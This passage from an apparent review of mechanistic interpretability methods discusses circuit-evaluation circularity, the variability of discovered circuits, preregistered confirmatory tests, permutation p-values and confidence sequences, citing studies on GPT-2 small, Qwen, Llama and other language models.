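Geng and colleagues argue that the score goes wrong for the same reason that Q beats P. Components inside a circuit depend on signals from outside it, and the ablation replaces those signals. To test this, they took 100 pairs that the score misranked on both sets of prompts and whose agreement differed by at least 0.5 points. They then restored some of the intact model's signals without changing either circuit.

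For each pair, they tried up to 50 random choices of which signals to restore. They counted a choice as a repair only if it corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts, and they found a repair for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 pairs, a repair worked when they restored about 5% of the groups of excluded connections, where each group consists of the inputs to one component.

This is strong evidence that the replaced signals can determine which circuit ranks higher, but weaker evidence that they caused the original mistake, because 50 attempts give two circuits with close scores many chances to swap ranks. It would help to know how often the same restorations overturn a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues also note that restored signals may supply information that the circuit couldn't compute on its own, so they don't propose the restored score as a replacement.

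Geng and colleagues measured agreement on new prompts with a different score, but they still used resample ablation. Their measure therefore can't detect a circuit that does well only under that method. They acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering the mechanism.

### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small ranks the wrong name above the right one on only about 1% of IOI prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would therefore agree with the model about 99% of the time without reproducing any of the model's errors. To account for this, Zhang, Geng and colleagues measured agreement separately on the prompts the model got right and those it got wrong (*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, 2026).

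Under mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit and circuits from three automated methods gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. With only two names to choose from, a circuit that failed to reproduce an error gave the right answer. Wang and colleagues' circuit corrected about 85% of the model's errors, even though its faithfulness by average logit difference was 0.956.

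Including errors in the search doesn't necessarily solve this, since all three automated methods searched for circuits that matched the model's whole output distribution, whether or not its answer was right. The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the problem either. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of the search examples wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its right answers on the test questions and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an IOI search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

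Part of the gap arises simply because models often make errors when two answers are nearly tied, and almost any disturbance can then change which answer the model chooses. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by similar margins. For one circuit in Llama-3.1 8B, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% in this comparison, below the 54.9% agreement on errors. On IOI, however, the gap remained for every circuit and type of ablation.

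They then searched for heads that Wang and colleagues' circuit lacked. They tested on a new set of 26,000 prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. Adding 63 combinations of a head and a token position raised the circuit's agreement with the model on those 225 from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered it on the rest by 0.41 percentage points. The larger circuit reproduced about 137 more of the model's errors but about 106 fewer of its correct answers, so agreement averaged over all prompts rose by only about 0.1 percentage points.

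The added heads reproduced more errors than matched random additions and more than a control that only biased the output, so they carry some information about which prompts the model gets wrong. The evaluation used new prompts, which rules out a result that holds only for the prompts used in the search. But it reused the search's main objective, agreement on errors, and its intervention, mean ablation.

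### How much circuits vary

A search may return a different circuit when the prompts or settings change, even if the score has no fault. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated a search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, drawing prompts with replacement. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between circuits (shared connections divided by all those in either circuit) was 0.561. At that overlap, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72.

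The average overlap was 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. That test left out one of the three tasks, so the result doesn't establish that circuits are more robust to paraphrasing than to resampling.

The instability begins with the effects of single connections. Méloux and colleagues measured these effects exactly for IOI in GPT-2 small and found that their standard deviation between prompts was often about half the mean. Most searches approximate the effects with gradients because exact measurement is slow, and the standard deviation of the approximated effects was often larger than their mean.

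Changing the method of estimating effects could remove nearly all the overlap between circuits. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two methods gave IOI circuits with an overlap of 0.071. But these circuits were tiny, with nine connections in one, six in the other, and one shared. Both disagreed with the model on about 69% of prompts, so they are poor evidence about the stability of circuits that reproduce the model's behavior.

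#### Thousands of ways to search

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices together for IOI in GPT-2 small, following a plan fixed in advance and using only options from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale converted each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Each statement named the part of the model where the circuit was concentrated and described the circuit's size as sparse, moderate or distributed.

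The two circuits in a pair led to different statements in 73.2% of cases. The most common statement, that the behaviour is located in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the circuits. The next most common, that it is located in the late layers, came from 28.5%. Standardising the evaluation metric reduced disagreement more than standardising any other choice, but only to 59.4% of pairs.

Much of this variation comes from circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 can't have an overlap above 0.001 with one of 10,000. Such pairs make up about 18% of the total, which helps to explain why the median overlap was only 0.04. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and removed size from the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. This suggests that the searches did find something, but researchers using different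 settings would still often disagree about where it is.

A paper may also fail to record a choice that affected which components were selected. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) reports in an appendix that repeating its selection of ten attention heads in Qwen as described in the main text recovers only three of them. Correcting the reference layer raises this to seven.

Agreement between circuits can also be an artifact of how heads with equal scores are ranked. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the ten highest-scoring heads in two versions of a model trained to write steps of mathematical proofs. The lists overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties, but the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke them at random.

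### Different circuits, same computation?

Low overlap is less worrying if the circuits are interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for copying circuits in five Pythia models, using rarer and more common words in separate searches. Circuits found with words from the same frequency band had an average overlap of 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model. Circuits found with words from different bands overlapped by only 0.01 to 0.03 less, so most of the variation was present even when word frequency didn't change.

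The differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits improved accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on the band they came from. The connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four larger models, but those common to every condition recovered only 14% to 71% across the five models.

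These tests might have missed real differences, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tried them on small transformers trained to copy under one cue and to use memorised answers under another. Ablations had already confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components in six of these models. The tests detected the difference in those models, which makes the negative result for word frequency more credible.

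Under resample ablation, which the search had also used, each band's connections still helped their own band slightly more than the others, by about 0.02 in accuracy. Under mean ablation, this advantage was not significant in any model. This fits Bayat Makou and colleagues' view that resampling produced the advantage, although the circuits also performed worse under mean ablation, which left less room for a difference.

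Mahale disputes that interchangeable circuits can explain the variation in *Explanation Multiplicity*. If the circuits did the same thing, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two circuits both succeeded or both failed on about 60% of prompts, but given their accuracies, chance would produce almost the same agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

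This is good evidence that the circuits in Mahale's collection are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show that good circuits use different mechanisms. Accuracy was as low as 51% at some sizes, and circuits with near-chance accuracy wouldn't be expected to fail on the same prompts. Kappa was also below 0.05 for circuits with about 95% accuracy, which is harder to explain this way. But the circuits came from different kinds of ablation, and some of their failures may depend on the replacement values. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, kept the search method fixed, and nearly all their circuits recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

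Some variation may also reflect real differences between prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that a model can use different mechanisms within a single task. It proposes grouping similar prompts before searching for circuits, because averaging over all prompts can merge several mechanisms into one circuit.

### Circularity, instability and redundancy

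An evaluation can be circular even when the search returns the same circuit every time. In the example with P and Q, the search selects Q on every new sample, and repeating the same ablation always confirms that choice. If a search instead returns a different circuit each time, any one of them could still pass an independent test.

Geng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found faults that repeating the original evaluation would miss, which is why their findings bear on circularity. If a score ranks the worse circuit higher, measuring it on new prompts can produce the same wrong ranking. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956 but corrects most of the model's errors, another average over prompts that the model mostly gets right will look just as good. Neither result proves that the search caused the fault. Geng and colleagues found misranking among circuits that no search had produced,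 and Wang and colleagues had found their circuit largely by hand.

Méloux and colleagues' and Mahale's results show instability. Noisy estimates make inflated effects more likely when researchers reuse examples, but low overlap between circuits is not evidence that anyone did so. Bayat Makou and colleagues' main result is redundancy, meaning that many sets of connections can support the same copying behaviour. This makes low overlap a weaker argument against a circuit, but the evaluation can still be circular. If the same score and ablation selected all the interchangeable circuits, they may all share the same fault.

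## Confirmatory tests on new data

A confirmatory test checks a claim on examples that weren't used to form it. New examples remove selection noise, but a researcher can still change the metric or the controls until the claim passes. The researcher therefore has to choose both before seeing the new results.

### What to fix before the test

Suppose a search suggests that head 9.6 helps GPT-2 small choose "Mary". A plan for testing this might contain:

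| Decision | Example | What the researcher could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Component and site | Head 9.6, before the output projection, at the final token | Report head 9.9 instead if it does better |
| Examples | 500 unused prompts | Add prompts until the result looks good |
| Intervention | Insert the head's output from a prompt with three different names | Try several replacements and report the largest effect |
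| Metric | Average fall in the logit difference | Switch to probability or accuracy |
| Controls | The other 11 heads in layer 9 | Pick controls that are known to do little |
| Exclusions | Prompts on which the intact model prefers the wrong name | Drop the prompts on which the edit failed |
| Pass mark | A fall of at least 0.5, and larger than for any control | Call any fall a success |

Exclusions can change a result even when the researcher has a good reason for them. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied cases where a language model writes a wrong plus or minus sign partway through a calculation. In Qwen-2.5-72B, the preference for the wrong sign peaked in the last quarter of the network in 61% of the held-out errors on one task. When they pooled both batches of data and kept only errors where the model clearly preferred the wrong sign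 at the end, the figure was 80%. They had planned to use all held-out errors and a pass mark of 60%, so the result passed narrowly.

### Private records, time stamps and public registration

A plan is more convincing if outsiders can check when the researcher wrote it. Huang reports deciding how to split the data before computing any head's effect, but readers cannot check this.

For *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) kept a private record that identifies each file by a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the file changes. The record's owner can show that a file still matches its hash, but a hash that nobody else has seen doesn't prove when the file existed. Shan distinguishes this record from a public preregistration.

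Agarwal and colleagues committed their plans to git. Each commit contained the predictions, the held-out cases and the list of layers to test. Git normally takes a commit's date from the author's computer, and the author can also set it by hand, so a hosting service's record of when it received the commit is better evidence of timing.

In public preregistration, the researcher files the test plan in a registry, such as the Open Science Framework, that keeps a dated copy the researcher can't alter. Readers can then check whether any planned tests are missing from the published results. Registration doesn't prove that the researcher hadn't already looked at the data.

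### Five heads and a thousand random draws

Huang compared two hooks on 100 of 200 copying prompts, the discovery set, and used the same prompts to pick five candidate heads: 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. Huang kept the other 100 prompts for testing those heads.

On the held-out prompts, zeroing one of these heads lowered the right word's log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.353 to 0.474. To judge whether this was large, Huang compared it with two kinds of matched control, each with 1,000 draws. The first drew five heads at random from all 144. The second drew five non-candidate heads from matching layers, with three from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11.

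| Heads | Average effect (nats) | Middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 0.412 | – |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

Layer matching matters because every later layer can use what an early head writes, so deleting an early head may hurt performance regardless of the task. Huang drew the three replacements in layer 0 without repetition, so one strong head could not have been the replacement for all three candidates.

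The p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of control draws and k is how many of them match or exceed the candidates. None of the 1,000 random draws did, so p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Adding one to each number counts the candidates as a possible draw and prevents a p-value of zero. It also means that the number of draws limits how small p can be. With 15 control draws, p can't fall below 1/16, or 0.0625, however large the candidates' effect is.

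This result rules out noise alone as the reason the five heads were selected. But the test is fairly easy to pass. The rank correlation between the 144 heads' effects on the two halves was 0.974, so the top five from one half were almost certain to beat five random heads on the other. A head whose removal disrupts everything the model does would also pass the test.

#### Are the heads specific to copying?

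Huang therefore subtracted each head's effect on addition problems from its effect on copying. The average difference was 0.139 nats for the candidate heads and 0.011 for random heads. Of the 1,000 random draws, 77 had an average difference at least as large as the candidates' (p = 0.078), a result Huang called suggestive.

Huang then repeated the whole procedure with 500 prompts per task, after committing to report the result whatever it was. The candidates still clearly beat both kinds of control on copying (p = 0.001). But their advantage on copying over addition fell from 0.078 to 0.056 nats, and more than a quarter of random draws did at least as well (p = 0.274). Without the second run, a reader might have taken the first estimate for a real effect that needed slightly more data.

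The larger run is evidence against a stable preference for copying, but it doesn't rule one out. More prompts reduce the noise in each head's measured effect, but not the real differences between heads, which also spread out the control draws. The comparison also treats a nat lost on addition as equivalent to a nat lost on copying, although the intact model assigned a far lower probability to the right sum than to the right word.

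On DistilGPT2, the same procedure selected different heads, and these were much more specific to copying (0.492 nats, p = 0.001). For both models, the held-out prompts came from the same generator as the discovery prompts, so the test provides little evidence about copying in ordinary text. Huang used only one split of the data, tested only zero ablation, and doesn't claim to know what the heads compute.

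### Testing whole circuits

An earlier set of tests required more of a circuit than having a larger effect than random heads. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied five tests to six published circuits. Two of the circuits were in transformers compiled from hand-written programs. The other four were in trained models and performed the IOI task, completing a year so that it is later than another, continuing a repeated sequence, and naming variables in Python documentation.

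Three of the tests were strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often.
- Independence: after the researchers remove the circuit, the remaining network's score should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit should matter more than a connection added at random.

Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. The sequence circuit passed independence and minimality, the Python circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and year circuits passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and 50% of the year circuit's with little loss of faithfulness.

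The null hypothesis in the equivalence and independence tests is that the circuit is ideal. A circuit therefore passes unless the data reveal a fault, and using fewer prompts makes passing easier. By contrast, too little data makes Huang's test harder to pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real fault. In the equivalence test, as in average faithfulness, errors in opposite directions can cancel.

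The other two tests compared each circuit with 100 random ones. To pass, a circuit had to beat at least 96 of them, which is significant evidence that it beats at least 90% of random circuits. In the first of these tests, which measured faithfulness, the IOI and year circuits outperformed even random circuits with 90% of the model's connections.

The second test measured the damage from removing a circuit. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. But under resample ablation, though not zero ablation, removing the IOI or year circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. The researchers concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge the circuit.

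### Checking results as they accumulate

Researchers often look at early results and stop when the evidence seems strong enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't allow for this. If an intervention has no effect and a researcher checks the interval at ten equally spaced points during data collection, it will exclude zero at least once about 19% of the time, not 5%.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval for every sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. The researcher can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason without losing this guarantee.

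For a score between 0 and 1, a simple interval for a sample size n chosen in advance is the average plus or minus

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the permitted chance of error, here 0.05. The simplest confidence sequence divides this chance among all possible sample sizes, giving sample size n a share of δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²). These shares add up to δ. With 2,000 prompts, the margin is 0.030 for the fixed interval and 0.070 for the sequence.

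A more efficient sequence also accounts for how much the scores vary. For patching recovery on the IOI task, it reduced the margin at 2,000 prompts to about 0.005. With it, Asiaee needed 102 prompts to establish that a 13-head circuit's average recovery was at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 for the simpler sequence.

#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average score over a population of inputs and interventions that the researcher declares, and it does not extend to a different population. Asiaee compressed a small network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test replaced some units' values with those from another image, in both the original and the compressed network, and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of having its value replaced,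 and 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

A guarantee about the average does not cover individual prompts either. Asiaee also limits each recovery to between 0 and 1, so a circuit that overshoots to 1.5 gets the same score as one that recovers exactly 1.

The researcher can concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they weight the scores to correct for it. Suppose the declared population has equal numbers of interventions A and B, A always scores 0 and B always scores 1. If 80% of the tests use A, the plain average is 0.2. Weighting each B result by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each A result by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 restores the correct average of 0.5. But in Asiaee's experiments, this approach wasn't clearly faster than ordinary random sampling at finding failures, and it was slower at establishing high scores.

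The basic guarantee also covers only one quantity chosen in advance. A researcher who tests all 144 heads and reports the best can divide δ by 144, which makes the fixed interval about 1.5 times as wide.

### Twenty-nine predictions about wrong signs

Agarwal and colleagues tested five models on two tasks, determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction to edit and the passing thresholds, and kept another 2,253 for testing. In each case they replayed the model's own solution up to the sign under study, then measured what they call the lead, which is the logit of the sign the model had written minus the logit of the other sign.

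Their main intervention uses a direction d, the unembedding vector for "−" minus the one for "+", multiplied by the final normalisation's learned scale. With d̂ as the same direction at unit length, they changed a layer's output h to

h − α(h·d̂)d̂

A dose of α = 1 removes h's component along the direction, while α = 3 reverses that component and doubles its size.

For each model they made six predictions. These covered how late the lead peaks, which layers raise it, how activations for the two signs differ, what happens when they weaken the signal, how it affects correct answers, and how many errors steering would reverse. The results were:

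| Model | Passed | Near miss | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1 | 4 | 0 |

In total, 23 of the 29 results in the table are passes. Gemma has five results because they withdrew one pass mark before taking any measurements. One of Llama's passes is exploratory because they added its steering test after fixing the plan. Llama also met 11 of the 12 pass marks in a separate plan for integrals, which the table doesn't include.

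The labels "pass", "near miss" and "miss" are not comparable across models. In both Gemma and Qwen, activations for the two signs differed in the opposite way from the prediction, but this was labeled a near miss for Gemma and a miss for Qwen. Mistral fell short of its pass mark for late peaks on integrals (55.7% against 60%) and was labeled a near miss. Phi also fell short on integrals (92.2% against 95%) but passed, because the two tasks were judged together under its plan.

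They also finalized the plans one after another, between 31 August and 15 September 2026, and used earlier models' results to set later pass marks. Each plan can still test its own model, but the 29 results are not independent tests of one original theory.

#### Predicting that steering would fail

The plan's prediction for Phi was that steering would reverse at most 10% of errors. On the held-out determinants it reversed 6 of 145, or 4.1%, compared with 27% to 58% in Gemma, Llama and Mistral. The prediction drew on Phi's discovery data, in which steering had reversed only 2 of 91 errors.

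Agarwal and colleagues call Phi the best-localised model because nearly all its leads peaked late in the network, but that measures depth, not how few components are involved. Their exploratory analysis found about fifteen layers contributing to the wrong sign, and the two layers they steered supplied only 19% of the MLPs' positive contribution on determinants and 26% on integrals. Removing the chosen layers lowered the lead by 0.19 on held-out determinants, while removing random sets of five layers lowered it by an average of 2.70. The results therefore show that late decisions can be hard to reverse, but not that this holds when a few known layers make the decision.

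### Passing because of the readout

Fixing a prediction in advance doesn't help if the prediction would come true whatever the model had learned. Agarwal and colleagues' steering test comes close to this, because the direction they subtract also determines the lead.

In Phi and Mistral, and in Llama on determinants, one of the steered layers is the last. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after that edit. If we ignore the change in the normalisation's denominator S, the edit changes the logit of "−" minus the logit of "+" by

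−α(h·d) / S

The quantity (h·d)/S is the layer's direct logit attribution. If the last layer favours "−" by this measure, subtracting the direction there must lower the lead of "−", and a larger dose must lower it further. Consistent with this, doses of 0.5, 1 and 2 at Llama's last layer lowered the average lead by 0.46, 0.91 and 1.83.

The random control can't reveal the problem. Llama-3.3-70B's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, and a random direction in that space typically has a cosine of about 0.01 with the sign direction. A random edit at the last layer would therefore change the lead by only about 1% as much as an edit of the same size along the sign direction, whatever the rest of the model does.

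The same algebra weakens another of their arguments. Attribution suggested that some layers always favour "−" while others strengthen whichever sign the model is already writing. Steering gave similar results, which they took as causal confirmation. But the two methods calculate nearly the same quantity at the last layer.

A reversal here means that the model would have written the other sign. A more demanding test would let the model continue and check whether it reaches the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues tried this on a few cases and the results agreed with the reversals, but at high doses the solutions often ended without a readable answer.

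Asiaee makes a similar distinction between estimating a quantity accurately and showing that it answers the question. Preregistration prevents researchers from switching later to a readout that gives more favorable results, but it doesn't make the original readout valid. They have to check its validity before fixing the plan, for example by calculating what the same edit would do in a network without the proposed mechanism.

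### One success among 36 candidates

Shan used a stricter selection procedure to test whether a model has a representation of an operation that works across notations. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to find the next, previous or mirror-image item in a list of 16. The items were the numbers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, or four-digit binary strings.

For example, Shan took the activations for the number 3, subtracted the one under "next" from the one under "previous", and added the difference to a run that asked for the letter after i. If the difference carries the change of operation, the answer should move from j towards h. The letter i corresponds to 8, not 3, so carrying over the answer for 3 wouldn't produce h.

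Shan tested 36 candidates, each combining a prompt style, a pair of notations and a change of operation. The tests ran first on a construction set, which also determined the layers to edit, and then on a confirmation set. To pass, a candidate had to work in both directions between the notations and beat both random edits of the same size and edits that carried the wrong operation.

Five candidates passed on the construction set and three on the confirmation set, but only one passed on both. This was the change from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, with one style of prompt. An overlap of one is weak evidence by itself, since choosing five and then three of the 36 candidates at random would produce some overlap 37% of the time. The candidate's p-value on the confirmation set is stronger evidence, at 0.0002 before correcting for the 36 candidates and 0.007 after.

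The successful edit recovered 55% of the difference between the two operations' answers, but an edit carrying the wrong operation recovered about 29%. So roughly half the effect wasn't specific to the intended operation.

Shan later repeated the test of this candidate with different software and got exactly the same estimates, which is good evidence that the original code worked. The repeat used the same model, layers and confirmation data, so it isn't a replication on new data. Both sets also cover all 16 items in each list, so the confirmation set doesn't test whether the operation extends to new items.

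### What a failed test can mean

Four of Shan's five passing constructions did not pass again. Two never reached the causal test because the model got too many of the confirmation prompts wrong. The other two reached it and had uncorrected p-values of 0.003 and 0.011, but correcting for 36 candidates raised these to 0.097 and 0.34.

These two would have had a better chance of passing if Shan had committed to correcting only for the candidates that passed on the construction set. With five candidates, the same correction method gives p-values of 0.012 and 0.032, both below the usual threshold of 0.05. Switching to this rule after seeing the results wouldn't be legitimate, but the comparison shows that these failures are only weak evidence of no effect.

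A small sample can also make a real effect fail the test. Suppose steering truly reverses 20% of errors, the pass mark is 20%, and the researcher has 25 held-out errors. Steering must then reverse at least five errors to pass, and by chance it will reverse fewer about 42% of the time. Researchers can avoid this by calculating, before they finalize the plan, how often a real effect of the expected size would pass.

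A test can also fail because the effect was predicted at the wrong layer. Agarwal and colleagues predicted that the difference between the two signs in Qwen would appear at layers 75 and 78, but it appeared at layer 79. They rightly counted this as a miss. Layer 79 is now a reasonable prediction, but testing it requires new cases because the prediction came from the held-out data.

They also blame the choice of layers for Gemma's four near misses. In their account, the plan named layers 55 and 58, but the held-out data later pointed to 58 and 60. This could explain at most one of the four:

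- The first pass mark counted peaks at layer 55 or later, so peaks at 58 and 60 already counted.
- The second required layers 55 and 58 to raise the lead. Layer 55 did and layer 58 didn't, yet 58 is the one they kept.
- The third failed at layers 58 and 60 themselves.
- The fourth involved removing several layers together, and a better choice of layers might have helped.

It is also unclear which layers the plan named. One appendix lists layers 55 and 58, while another describes 58 and 60 as the pair fixed in advance. The steering test that Gemma passed had 18 reversals, the same total reported for layers 58 and 60. If the test used that pair, either the first appendix is wrong or the only pass didn't come from the planned layers.

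Phi's steering result is a more informative negative. The edit reversed the sign in 6 of 145 cases, so the 95% interval for the true rate extends only to about 9%, below the plan's 10% limit. The edit clearly reached the readout, since it lowered the lead by an average of 8 logits. It rarely reversed the sign because the initial lead was so large, with a median of 17.8 on the discovery determinants. The result applies only to doses up to 3. At a dose of 12, editing a single layer reversed 12 of 57 discovery errors on determinants and 29 of 40 on integrals.
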